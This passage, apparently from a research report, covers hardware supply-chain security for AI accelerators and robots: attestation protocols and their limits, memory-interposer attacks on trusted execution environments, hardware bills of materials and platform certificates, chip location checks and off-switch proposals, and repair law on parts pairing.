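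Zhang and colleagues wrote the protocol as a mathematical model and proved its properties in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The work took about eight person-months and 306 lemmas, and the journal version by Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2025) has 348 lemmas. In the model, authentication succeeds only if the secondary processor and the certificates are genuine and nobody has changed the messages. The proof assumes that nobody can break the cryptography, and it covers the model rather than the program that runs on the server. The team checked its C code against the model by hand, and the journal version adds a comparison with code generated from the model.

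The program caught all six kinds of attack that the team tried in a simulator, but these tests were fairly mild and did not include a malicious chip on a real board. The "replaced" processor was a normal simulated one with a different private key, an extra simulated processor acted as the interposer, and shared memory stood in for the wiring between processors.

PA-Boot added 4.98 per cent to the number of instructions needed to start Linux. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the extra instructions would take about 15 milliseconds on a real processor. That estimate assumes the two processors work at the same time, but they take turns during part of the exchange. Applying the same arithmetic to their combined 87.6 million instructions gives about 25 milliseconds, which is still negligible for a server that takes minutes to start.

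PA-Boot relies more heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the makers of the chips, the board and the finished server are trustworthy, so it doesn't address a Trojan inserted at the foundry. It makes the same assumption about the boot processor, whose identity the management controller is supposed to check beforehand. An attacker with enough access to swap a processor could probably also swap a replaceable control card, so something else has to check the controller first.

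A genuine replacement processor would also fail the check until the maker issued a certificate for it and someone stored that certificate on the board. This gives the maker some control over repairs, including those by people it hasn't authorised.

SPDM is a much larger protocol and harder to verify. Zhang and colleagues point out that Cas Cremers and colleagues verified SPDM 1.2 as four separate models, which could miss attacks that mix messages from different modes. Cremers's group later analysed the modes together, found an attack that broke authentication, and proposed a fix.

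### What a valid answer leaves open

A valid answer shows that a genuine chip signed the challenge and that its measured firmware matches a known version. Whether this catches a bad part depends on what is wrong with it.

| Problem | Does attestation expose it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy GPU, or an older GPU with false markings | Yes | It has no valid certificate for the model on the label |
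| Altered firmware | Yes, if the measurements include that firmware | The hash doesn't match |
| Old firmware with a known flaw | Only if the verifier rejects that version | The maker's signature and the hash are genuine |
| Genuine GPU moved to another board | Usually not | The chip still has its own key |
| Tampered voltage regulator beside the GPU | No | The report doesn't measure the regulator's behaviour |
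| Trojan added at the foundry | No | The factory gives the altered chip a genuine key |
| Fake part that relays challenges to a genuine one | Only with a further check on where the answer comes from | The signature is genuine |

The PMFault attack is an example of the regulator problem, because Intel's attestation didn't cover the management controller that set the voltage. Measuring the controller's firmware would have exposed an altered version, but Supermicro's own vulnerable firmware would have matched the reference values.

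The same reasoning applies to HAMLOCK's Trojan, which changes an answer after the chip has calculated it. The chip's key and firmware are genuine, and the hashes don't depend on the logic gates that run the firmware. A foundry that altered every chip in a production run would therefore get them all certified, unless the designer found the change by comparing samples with the design file.

Attesting more parts can make some of these attacks harder. If the management controller and network card also have roots of trust, a verifier can check them separately. But each check covers only the chip that signs, not the copper, capacitors and regulators between chips.

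### Attacks through the memory slots

Three studies published in 2025 attacked attestation by placing an interposer between a server's CPU and its memory modules. They targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protections such as Intel's SGX that isolate and encrypt the memory of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for a whole virtual machine.

All three attacks exploit the way these server CPUs encrypt memory. The encrypted text depends only on the key, the memory address and the data, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker who watches the memory can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets without knowing the key. An attacker who can redirect memory accesses can also make the CPU accept data from the wrong place.

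| Study | Memory | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Read protected data from Intel SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Read and wrote SGX-protected memory, and inserted backdoors into virtual machines protected by AMD |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Took attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and a program's signing key from a virtual machine protected by AMD |

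Battering RAM also bypassed firmware changes that AMD had made after an earlier attack (The Hacker News, 2025). TEE.fail matters more for current hardware because it works on recent Intel and AMD server CPUs. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put the cost of their equipment at under $1,000 in their poster *TEE.fail*. An earlier study had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

With a stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports that appeared to come from a fully updated, protected Intel server. They also showed a customer's verifier the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if that GPU were theirs. They could then run AI workloads without protection while the checks passed, and they didn't need to extract a key from the GPU. This is the relay problem in practice, and it suggests that checking the CPU's and GPU's reports together helps only while the CPU's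 report is trustworthy.

The attacker needs physical access to the server, and TEE.fail also requires control of its operating system. Someone who owns the machine and rents it to others, as in some cryptocurrency networks, can easily meet these conditions. They are harder to meet for an outsider attacking a large cloud provider. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers also think that an attacker could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. This seems more plausible for Battering RAM than for TEE.fail, which needed a separate instrument to record the memory traffic.

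The risk is smaller for a buyer checking whether a new GPU is genuine, because they can test it in their own server, where nobody else controls the CPU. A remote customer has only the signed reports, and so depends much more on keys staying secret.

#### Replies and fixes

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption does not protect against attackers with a physical interposer, and that it would not assign the attacks an entry in the public vulnerability database. It added that an integrity-checking mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later TEE.fail attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no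 fix.

This position is consistent with what both companies had published earlier, but many customers evidently expected more. Chuang and colleagues found several services that rely on TEEs so that users don't have to trust the server's owner.

A complete fix would probably require new hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing CPUs. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because it encrypted the same data differently each time, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this method of encryption when it raised the limit to a terabyte. Sakurai (2026) judges in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

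Sakurai's workaround is to verify which organisation controls a server. A company that runs a guarded data centre reads the unique chip number from each CPU's attestation evidence and signs a certificate for that number. A remote customer checks the normal attestation, then checks that its chip number matches a certificate from the company. An attacker who relays a report from a CPU at home would present a chip number the company hasn't certified. A stolen attestation key wouldn't help, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from.

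The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available. AMD and Intel have similar schemes, but each covers only that company's processors. AMD gives registered cloud providers a special signing key for their servers, while Intel lets a server's owner sign a certificate for it. An alternative that relies on a TPM took 300 to 550 milliseconds per report and requires trusting the TPM as well.

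The workaround assumes that the organisation's own hardware is clean. Sakurai explicitly excludes supply-chain tampering and attackers inside the data centre. If someone put an interposer in a memory module before delivery, the organisation would certify the compromised server along with the rest. The buyer therefore has to inspect the modules, which is fairly practical because an interposer adds parts between the memory and its slot, or inside the module.

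### Parts that cannot sign

A part can use a protocol like PA-Boot only if it has its own private key, read-only storage for the maker's root certificate or a hash of it, and a circuit that can calculate signatures. Accelerators, management controllers and network cards can meet these requirements, but most parts in a robot or on an accelerator board can't.

Joint drives are a promising middle case because they already contain microcontrollers. *LIRA-V* (2021) describes an attestation protocol for small RISC-V microcontrollers in which two devices check each other. An automated analysis that assumed unbreakable cryptography found no attacks on the protocol. A robot's computer could use a similar protocol to check every joint drive at start-up.

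The robot's wiring limits signing more than the microcontroller does. A standard CAN message carries at most 8 bytes, so a 64-byte signature needs at least eight messages. At the usual top speed of a million bits per second, these take about a millisecond. That delay is easily acceptable once at start-up, but a joint that signed every position reading at 1,000 readings per second would fill the bus by itself. Engineers can instead use the start-up check to agree on a shared key, then attach an authentication code of a few bytes to each reading. This would also stop a tampered wrist from imitating an elbow, as long as the wrist doesn't have the elbow's key.

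An analogue sensor has no processor, so any signature has to come from the chip that converts its voltage into numbers. The signature shows which converter produced a number, but it can't reveal a SenTrojan circuit in the amplifier before the converter. Detecting that circuit takes another sensor or a physical test.

A motor has no chip either, but its drive already measures current, so it could estimate the resistance and inductance of the motor's coils and compare them with factory values. This might expose a cheap copy with thinner wire. Small differences in resistance would be hard to detect, because copper's resistance rises by about 0.4 per cent per degree, or about 10 per cent when a motor warms by 25 °C. A weakened gear or bearing wouldn't affect these measurements.

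Some voltage regulators contain a controller that reports a model number over the management bus, but a counterfeiter can program the same number into a fake. A regulator maker could add a signing circuit, which would make counterfeiting much harder. A secure element would cost more than the capacitor, resistor or connector it protected, and an accelerator board may carry hundreds or thousands of these parts.

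A maker could attach a tag with a secure element to a more expensive passive part, such as a gearbox. The tag would prove its own identity but nothing about the gears, so it would help only if it could not be removed intact. Otherwise, a counterfeiter might move tags from scrapped gearboxes to fake ones.

Checking the small parts on a board together is more practical. A maker could measure each finished board's impedance curve, then sign and publish the record, and a buyer with the right instrument could repeat the measurement on arrival. Comparing a board with its own record should avoid some of the false alarms that PDNPulse raised when genuine boards came from different batches. However, the maker would have to measure every board, and a compromised voltage regulator that behaved normally during the measurement could still pass.

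## Can records of origin and purchasing rules keep bad parts out?

Most parts on an accelerator board, and many in a robot, have no cryptographic key to sign with, so a buyer has to rely on a record to know where they came from. The record should name the part, the firm that made it and every firm that handled it afterwards. It also has to match the physical part, because an accurate record may belong to a different one.

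Few buyers have complete records of a machine's origin. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) write in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that organisations typically accept a delivered machine's history without any technical check. Buyers with more resources may examine a supplier's practices, spot-check deliveries or ask for a certificate of conformity, which is the supplier's own written promise.

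### A parts list for hardware

A hardware bill of materials is a structured list of a product's parts and their suppliers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and a group of companies and government bodies wrote a voluntary template for such lists, *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023).

The lists are nested. For an accelerator server, the top list might name the GPU tray, the control module and the power supplies. A second list would break the tray down into accelerator modules, and a third would break each module down into its processor, regulators and connectors. Without the lower lists, a buyer would see the tray but not the regulators inside it. For a chip, the framework recommends naming the company that sells it, the foundry that made it, and the firm that packaged and tested it, with the location of each.

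CISA describes using the lists to check that a product complies with the law, find security risks, and predict shortages. The lists should work fairly well for all three when the risk is a known supplier. If a distributor turns out to have sold fake regulators, a server maker can search its lists for every product that contains that distributor's parts.

The lists are much less useful for finding an altered part, partly because they describe a product and not an individual machine. The template has a field for the percentage of a component that comes from each supplier, so a list could show that two firms each supply half of the regulators without showing which firm made the ones on the buyer's board. It has fields for part numbers and batch codes, but no separate field for a component's serial number and none for the freight companies, warehouses and repairers that handled the part. The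 framework covers who provided the firmware but not the firmware's history.

Part names can also be ambiguous. CISA's example is "Samsung DDR4 64GB Memory", which fits 21 different part numbers. A single part can also have several names. Qualcomm sells one chip as both the Snapdragon 888 and the SM8350, and after Cisco bought Cerent, some Cerent parts got new Cisco numbers. Software that compares two parts lists may therefore miss a real difference or report one that doesn't exist.

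The framework does not specify how a buyer could verify that a list is accurate, or whether customers have any right to receive one. CISA has since marked its 2023 announcement of the framework as archived content that may not reflect current policy. The label is on the announcement, so it is only weak evidence that CISA has abandoned the framework.

### Signing the list at the factory

A platform certificate solves part of this problem. It is a signed list of the parts in one machine, and it refers to a key in that machine's TPM or another root of trust. A certificate copied to a different machine will fail the check because that machine has a different key.

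The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that also defines the TPM, publishes the format. An entry can give a component's maker, model and serial number. The current version, 2.1, dates from January 2026, and the group presents its component list as an answer to calls for a hardware bill of materials. NSA's *Which Spec Version?*, part of the guide to an open-source tool that creates these certificates, recommends the 2.1 format for new work and the older ones for compatibility. NSA is therefore helping buyers detect the kind of tampering its own staff carried out on routers they intercepted in transit.

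Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) added a way for a component's entry to refer to that component's own certificate, so that the certificates form a tree. The current version also accepts roots of trust designed for very small devices. Together, these features could suit a robot, because the maker of a joint drive could sign a certificate for each drive and the robot's certificate could refer to all of them.

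A tree of certificates would fill part of a gap that DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021) identified in *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*. They found no existing set of measures that covered trust in a whole robot, whose parts may come from several vendors. But the certificates would only establish which parts the robot contains. DiLuoffo and Michalson also warn that a part that works as designed can make the whole system behave unexpectedly when combined with others.

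NIST's project tested platform certificates on laptops and servers from several makers, including Dell and HP. For the Dell laptops, a factory tool collected data on the components, created a certificate that referred to the laptop's TPM, and signed it with a key kept in a protected device at the factory. When a laptop arrived, an administrator booted it from a trusted operating system on the network instead of its own disk. A program then read the TPM's details and listed the components it could find. A separate server checked the signatures and compared this list with the certificate.

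Dell's server check works without a network connection. It verifies the certificate's signature and makes the management controller prove that it holds the matching private key. It compares the parts only after these two steps, and lists any that someone has swapped or removed.

To simulate a swap, Diamond and colleagues gave the checking software the parts file for a different Intel machine, and then the wrong certificate. They also changed the virtual hardware of a simulated computer. The checks failed each time, as they should. These tests are good evidence that the software detects when a machine differs from its list, but they did not include a fake part that copied the identity of a real one. Diamond and colleagues state that their analysis was not an attempt to attack the system. The NSA describes the checking server that Diamond and colleagues used for the laptops as a prototype unsuitable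 for production.

### Following one memory module

Suppose a server leaves the factory with a 64-gigabyte memory module whose serial number ends in 41. The parts list for that server model might describe the module only as Samsung memory, but the platform certificate gives its maker, model and serial number. When the server arrives, the checking software finds the same module, so the server passes.

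Two years later the module fails, and a technician replaces it with one whose serial number ends in 87. The next check fails because the number on record still ends in 41. The software can't distinguish an ordinary repair from a malicious swap, so someone has to record the change. The NIST project demonstrated several ways to do this.

| Method | Who signs the new record | What happens to the old one |
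|---|---|---|
| New certificate | The owner, in NIST's test | The new certificate replaces it |
| Delta certificate, which lists only the changes | Usually the owner | It stays, and the changes form a chain |
| Intel's system | Intel, after the owner uploads the new configuration | Intel generates a new version |
| Dell's servers | Dell, after its own technician scans the server | Dell signs a new parts list |

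A delta certificate preserves the most history, because a later buyer can see that module 87 replaced the original module, 41. It doesn't show where module 87 was before the repair. Tracing that would require records from the module's maker and distributors.

Under the Trusted Computing Group's rules, anyone can issue a certificate, and whoever checks the machine decides which issuers to trust. If an owner accepts changes signed by its own technicians, a dishonest technician can make a bad module look legitimate. If the owner accepts only the server maker's signature, it depends on the maker for every repair, which also affects independent repair shops.

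Large owners also have to keep the records up to date. In a data centre with 10,000 servers and 32 memory modules in each, a 1 per cent annual failure rate would mean replacing 3,200 modules a year. If technicians forgot to record 2 per cent of those replacements, checks would find 64 mismatches a year with an innocent explanation. Staff used to explaining away such mismatches may not look closely at one caused by a malicious swap.

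Even careful records can list a counterfeit part as genuine. A memory module usually reports its maker, model and serial number from a small onboard chip, and a forger can often write false values into that chip. If the technician unknowingly fitted a counterfeit, the delta certificate would accurately record what the module reported, with a valid signature. An interposer fitted under a genuine module, as in the attacks on server memory, might not change the reported identity at all.

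The Seagate hard drives in NIST's project contained their own keys, so they could sign a challenge from the server and report signed measurements of their firmware. A counterfeit with only a copied serial number could not correctly sign the challenge.

### When a true record describes the wrong part

A record can be accurate and correctly signed even when the part it accompanies is fake. In the Supermicro export case, for example, serial-number labels from other machines were allegedly moved to staged replica servers. Several common measures protect the record or the packaging, but they differ in how firmly they link the record to the part.

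| Measure | What connects it to the part | How a bad part can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Parts list | Names and part numbers | A forger prints the right markings |
| Platform certificate | The machine's key, plus the identities that its parts report | A fake copies the reported identity |
| Tamper-evident seal | Glue, or a fragile label | Someone altered the part before sealing, or copied the seal |
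| Tag containing a chip | Its attachment to the part | Someone moves the tag intact |
| Shared ledger | Nothing physical | Someone enters a false part, or copies a true entry |
| Key inside the part | The chip itself | Someone altered the chip before it received its key |

Tamper-evident seals are useful for a particular stage, such as the journey from the factory to the buyer. They work best if the maker photographs each seal and sends the pictures separately, because an attacker then has to reproduce the exact scratches and wrinkles of that label. An agency that can intercept a shipment may be able to do that, but most counterfeiters wouldn't bother.

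Some computers have an electronic version. HP's laptops in the NIST project had a sensor that detected the removal of the cover and disabled the laptop until an administrator unlocked it. This is practical for an office laptop that people rarely open. Regular work on a robot's joints would set off the sensor often, and somebody would have to decide whether each opening was legitimate. The sensor also can't detect tampering that happened before the factory switched it on.

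Another approach is to attach a tiny chip to the part as an identity tag. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, explored this in an earlier programme called SHIELD. As with a tag on a gearbox, the record stays with the part only if removing the tag destroys it. Even then, if somebody altered a chip before it was tagged, a genuine tag would only make that chip look more trustworthy.

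A designer can avoid the attachment problem by building the identifier into the chip. DiLuoffo and Michalson mention TrustChain, a design tool from the software company Mentor Graphics that embeds a unique number for tracking a chip through its life. The number is easy to copy, like any serial number, so the chip also needs a secret key.

#### Shared ledgers

In a shared ledger, several firms hold copies of the same history, and each new entry contains a hash of earlier ones, so no single firm can rewrite an old entry without the others noticing. This is useful if a distributor might want to change a date or hide a sale, but it doesn't stop the distributor from entering false information.

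A ledger can detect some fakes by finding duplicates. If two owners register memory modules with the same maker and serial number, at least one of the modules is misidentified. This works better the more often a forger reuses a serial number. Suppose 30 per cent of owners register their parts, independently of one another. If a forger copies a serial number onto a single fake, there is only a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that both the fake and the original are in the ledger. If the forger puts the same number on 100 fakes, about 30 of them will be registered, and the duplication will be obvious.

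A shared ledger is therefore much better at catching a careless mass counterfeiter than a saboteur. Someone who swaps a module in transit keeps the original, so no duplicate ever appears. An ordinary database run by the maker would catch the same duplicates more cheaply. A ledger has an advantage only if the firms don't trust any one of them to keep the records.

### Rules about who made a part

Governments also restrict which companies' products they will buy or admit. Section 889 of the US defence authorisation law for 2019 bars the government from obtaining telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from certain companies, including the radio maker Hytera. The ban also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates, so, as CISA points out, a buyer has to recognise that PowerTrunk-branded equipment also comes from Hytera.

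Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, US customs officials presume that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region is barred from import, unless the importer can show otherwise. The Act covers materials as well as finished goods, so an importer may need to know the origin of a component several suppliers back in the supply chain.

A federal ban on buying certain Chinese chips, due to take effect in December 2027, will create a similar task for electronics. Even a small robot contains dozens of chips, and its maker may never have chosen most of them. A joint actuator comes with a microcontroller inside, and the actuator's supplier may change that microcontroller from one batch to the next. A parts list that names the foundry for each chip would let the robot maker check whether a robot contains banned chips, if every supplier in the chain provided its own list.

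CISA makes a good argument for keeping detailed parts lists in this case. A supplier's statement that its product complies with the rules is reliable only on the day it is made, because governments change which companies are barred. The owner of a parts list can check it again after each change, and might find that machines already in service contain parts from a newly barred company.

Rules based on the maker's identity address the danger that a maker might alter its products, or have to do so for its government. Ordinary testing is bad at finding such changes, so avoiding a distrusted maker may be the most practical defence. But the rules don't involve testing the parts, so they exclude a good chip from a barred company and admit an altered chip from an approved one. A buyer who checked the brand on the exploding pagers only against a list of distrusted countries might have found nothing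 wrong.

Rules about where to buy are more useful against counterfeits. A company can require its staff to buy parts only from the maker or its authorised distributors, and CISA includes this among the internal policies that a parts list could help to check. Many of the suspect parts in ERAI's reports were still in production, so buyers could presumably have found genuine ones through authorised channels. The rule is harder to follow for discontinued parts, such as spare motor drives for a robot that is kept running for fifteen years after its maker stopped selling them.

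An official certificate can also cover less of a product than its buyer assumes. DiLuoffo and Michalson give the example of INTEGRITY, an operating-system core from Green Hills that achieved a high security rating. The evaluation left out device drivers and the hardware that the software ran on. A machine could therefore satisfy a purchasing rule that demanded a rated component and still have serious flaws in its other parts.

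### Where is an exported accelerator?

Sellers must also keep records, because export rules make them responsible for where their accelerators go. In July 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that NVIDIA had cut the number of its approved customers in Asia and sent inspectors to check that businesses were genuine. The report linked this to pressure from Washington. Inspectors who check serial numbers can be fooled, as the Supermicro case suggests, so some American policymakers want the chip itself to provide evidence of its location. The Chip Security Act is an attempt to write location checks into US law.

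One way to check a location is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a cryptographic challenge from a server in a known place. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore sends a challenge and gets a valid answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because signals can't travel faster than light. The chip therefore can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, even if a smuggler relays the challenge. A dummy server couldn't give a valid answer because it doesn't have the key.

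A slow answer to the test doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks add delays, and a chip in Singapore with a poor connection might take 30 milliseconds. If someone extracts the private key, they can leave a small computer with the key in Singapore and send the accelerator elsewhere. A timing fingerprint of the GPU, like the one Tee and Happel tested on rented H200s, might help with stolen keys, because copying a key doesn't copy the hardware. A chip that never connects to the internet can't answer, so the authorities would have to decide whether to treat silence as evidence of smuggling.

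#### The argument about backdoors

A location check can worry the country that buys the chips, because the circuit reports to a foreign company or government and the chips' owner can't remove it. China's 2025 accusation that NVIDIA had built tracking and remote shutdown into the H20 is poorly supported, but the worry is reasonable if American politicians are openly discussing such functions.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design in which the chip stops working unless it keeps receiving permission. The objection that a shutdown command couldn't reach a GPU therefore doesn't apply to this design, though it is a good objection to a switch that waits for a command.

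Petrie would put thousands of small "security blocks" in each accelerator, each controlling something essential, such as an addition circuit or a switch that directs data. A block's allowance is zero when the power comes on. To raise it, the block creates a random number, which the owner sends to an authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature. Every operation then lowers the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip, so disconnecting the accelerator from the internet would only make it stop sooner.

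Petrie estimates that one block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the transistors in an H100. A smuggler would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. The proposal is a design on paper. An owner would easily notice such a system because the accelerator would need regular licences. Nobody has shown that the H20 contains one.

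One of Petrie's goals is to protect buyers by ensuring that nobody can use the blocks to stop legitimate work, copy data out of the chip or alter its calculations. To find malicious changes, he suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of the finished chips. A foreign buyer without the design files would find this difficult and would mostly have to trust the seller's account of what the blocks do.

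The licences would also make the buyer dependent on whoever holds the signing keys. If the authority lost every copy of the keys, the accelerators would stop permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups of the keys in several places, and issuing licences that last for days so that a broken connection doesn't stop work immediately. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together, mainly to protect against theft of a key.

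Shared control might reduce the distrust between governments, depending on how many signatures each licence needs. If both the buyer's and the seller's governments had to sign, either could shut the chips down by refusing. If one signature were enough, the buyer's government could approve every licence itself, and the switch would be useless to the seller. Requiring two of three signatures, with a neutral party holding the third key, would avoid both problems if the two governments could agree on a neutral party.

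## Should a machine refuse parts its maker has not approved?

Once a machine can check the identity of its parts, its maker can program it to reject any that fail. This is one use of parts pairing, which the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) defines as "using software to identify component parts through a unique identifier". Typically the maker keeps a record of which part belongs in which machine, and the software compares that record with the parts it finds. If they differ, the software may ignore the new part, switch off some functions or show a warning. Even a genuine part from another machine of the same model can fail the check until someone with the maker's tools updates the record.

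Repair shops and phone makers have argued for years about whether a device should refuse parts its maker has not approved. The stakes are higher with robots and accelerators, because a bad joint can injure someone and a scrapped accelerator can waste $30,000.

### The case for refusal

*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes a hypothetical attack called "Malicious Repair". A domestic robot with a broken arm goes to a local repair shop. The repairer fits a new arm but also installs a hardware backdoor on the camera to steal credit card numbers or footage for blackmailing the owners.

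The owner would probably not notice, because the arm works again. Colledanchise points out that altered hardware can change data before it reaches the operating system, which makes the change hard to detect, and that an owner will struggle to regain control of a machine once an attacker has had access to the hardware. Mass production should also make such attacks easier, since a skilled person who takes one robot apart learns how to attack every robot of that model. Even an honest repairer could install a malicious part, as the experiments with malicious phone screens showed.

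A lock that rejects unapproved parts can stop a bad part before it does anything. A joint with a frozen encoder, for example, might swing as soon as the motors start, before anyone has read a warning. A lock also protects people who never agreed to the repair, such as visitors, hospital patients and the robot's next owner. It makes stolen and counterfeit parts less valuable too, because fewer machines will accept them.

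Parts pairing would stop Colledanchise's repairer from swapping the camera for an altered one, if the original camera has a key that the repairer can't copy. It probably wouldn't stop the repairer from soldering a small circuit to the original camera, because the camera would still pass the identity check. A dishonest technician at an authorised repair centre could do the same, and might also have the tools to pair an altered part.

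### The case for repair

The strongest evidence on cost comes from Chinese workshops that repair NVIDIA accelerators. In BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), one firm says it charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU and repairs up to 500 AI chips a month. Another says it can repair up to 200 a month, charging about 10 per cent of the original price.

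NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. If its GPUs accepted only parts it had approved, Chinese owners of restricted models would probably have to scrap them when they failed. Supporters of export controls might welcome that, but it has nothing to do with protecting owners from bad parts.

An NVIDIA spokesperson said that only the company and its authorised partners can provide the service customers need, and called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The workshops' orders suggest that unapproved repair is workable, at least for ordinary faults. Because the workshops replace parts without NVIDIA's help, no lock seems to block these repairs. NVIDIA does require DGX owners to use only its replacements, but that rule is an instruction to customers. For other products, NVIDIA usually replaces defective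 GPUs under a warranty that normally lasts three years. Industry sources say GPUs need repair after two to five years, so some faults will appear after the warranty ends.

Robot makers' policies are harder to find. In *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)*, Mayoral-Vilches (2022) claims that most robot makers oppose repairs or make them difficult, and that they take several years on average to fix known security flaws. The manual's introduction gives no figures for individual makers, so this is an experienced researcher's opinion. If the claim is right, owners have good reason not to let the maker alone decide which parts are safe.

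*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* argues for a right to repair in robotics, to reduce waste and let owners reuse components in other robots. A strict pairing system could prevent a working joint motor from a scrapped robot from being used in another. The thesis also treats taking robots apart as a way to find security flaws, so locks that obstruct repairers may also obstruct people looking for backdoors.

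Locks can also make a machine hard to repair after its maker closes. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) mentions a community project at the Ithaca Ecovillage in New York State to replace the boards in JuiceBox car chargers, whose maker, Enel X, closed its North American charging business in 2024. The owners could do this because one board controls the charger. A robot whose joints, battery and main computer all check each other would be much harder to repair, because someone would have to replace or reprogram every part that performs a check.

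Repair campaigners also suspect that makers use security as a pretext. When Oregon was considering its ban, an Apple manager testified that the company agreed with "the vast majority" of the bill, according to Silicon Florist's *Right to repair* (2024). But Apple opposed the limits on parts pairing, citing safety, security and privacy. iFixit, which campaigns for repair and sells parts, replied that other major phone makers allowed screen and battery replacements without such restrictions. That is a fair objection to a blanket lock, though other makers may have accepted more risk. A lock that rejects even genuine second-hand parts is more suspect, because its only obvious security purpose is to deter theft.

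### What the law says

The European Union's repair directive has applied since 31 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*. Article 5, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)155* (2024), bars makers of listed products from using hardware or software techniques that impede repair. They also must not obstruct independent repairers who use second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that meet legal requirements such as product safety rules. The directive covers goods that consumers buy.

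Servers are on the list, but that probably does little for AI data centres. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/424* (2019), which defines these servers, leaves out those with more than four processor sockets and some rack-sized systems. It calls for the Commission to consider exempting servers with integrated accelerators from certain requirements, which implies that it otherwise covers them. However, a company that buys such a server for its business is not a consumer, so the rule would matter mainly to someone who bought a server for private use.

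The list has no general entry for robots. It names vacuum cleaners, and the European Circular Economy Stakeholder Platform's *Right to repair* repeats this without qualification, but the entry refers to an older European Commission regulation that excludes robot and battery-powered models. Right to Repair Europe's *The Right to Repair Directive* adds that this regulation contains no repair requirements, so the entry has no effect until a new regulation replaces the old one. In a draft, the European Commission (2023) proposed to include robot vacuum cleaners, but Right to Repair Europe knows of no timetable for a new regulation.

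Oregon's ban on parts pairing covers electronics that people generally use at home, if the maker first made and sold them after 1 January 2025. The maker may not use pairing to block a working replacement part, even one it hasn't approved, or to reduce the product's performance. It also may not use pairing to trigger misleading warnings that the owner can't immediately dismiss. The exclusions include medical devices, motor vehicles, power tools and garden equipment.

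| Product | EU repair directive | Oregon's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator server bought by a company | No | No |
| Graphics card for a home computer | Not listed | Probably |
| Household robot | Not listed | Probably, unless it is a medical device |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Not yet | Probably |
| Robot lawnmower | Not listed | Probably not, as garden equipment |
| Factory robot | No | No |

Neither law has a general security exception. The EU directive allows techniques that impede repair if "legitimate and objective factors" justify them, and it lists intellectual property as one such factor but doesn't mention security. A maker could still argue that security counts, probably with more success for a lock that rejects unsigned firmware in a joint drive than for one that rejects every outside part. Courts have had little time to settle the question. The maker would also need evidence,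 because under the adopted text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), false claims about the safety risks of independent repair could be an unfair commercial practice.

Oregon lets a maker use pairing to limit a battery that has overheated, and doesn't require makers to provide tools that override anti-theft or privacy measures without permission from the owner who set them. It makes repairers responsible for some of the security instead. Independent shops need a recognised certification and must tell customers before a repair whether they will fit used parts or parts from another supplier. These rules help when the shop is honest, but the repairer Colledanchise describes would lie about the parts.

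The ban has had little force so far. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each day of a violation, but only for violations from 1 July 2027, according to the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1596 -7, -9, -10, -12, -15 Staff Measure Summary*.

### Designs between refusal and acceptance

A maker has options besides blocking every unapproved part or accepting any part that fits. These options differ mainly in who decides whether a part is acceptable, which in practice means who holds the cryptographic keys used to authenticate parts.

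| Design | Who holds the keys | What it can stop | Cost to the repairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse unapproved parts | The maker | Fakes and swapped parts that lack a valid key | The whole job, unless the maker supplies parts and pairing tools |
| Warn and log | The maker identifies genuine parts, and the machine signs its log | Fakes sold as genuine, if someone reads the warning | Little work, but some worried customers |
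| Reduce force or speed | The maker | Some injuries, but no spying | Customers get a weaker machine back |
| Owner approves the part | The owner | Swaps that the owner didn't agree to | A wait for the owner's approval |
| Independent bodies certify parts | Several certifiers | Fakes and poorly made designs | Dearer parts, and no home-made ones |
| Accept everything | Nobody | Nothing | None |

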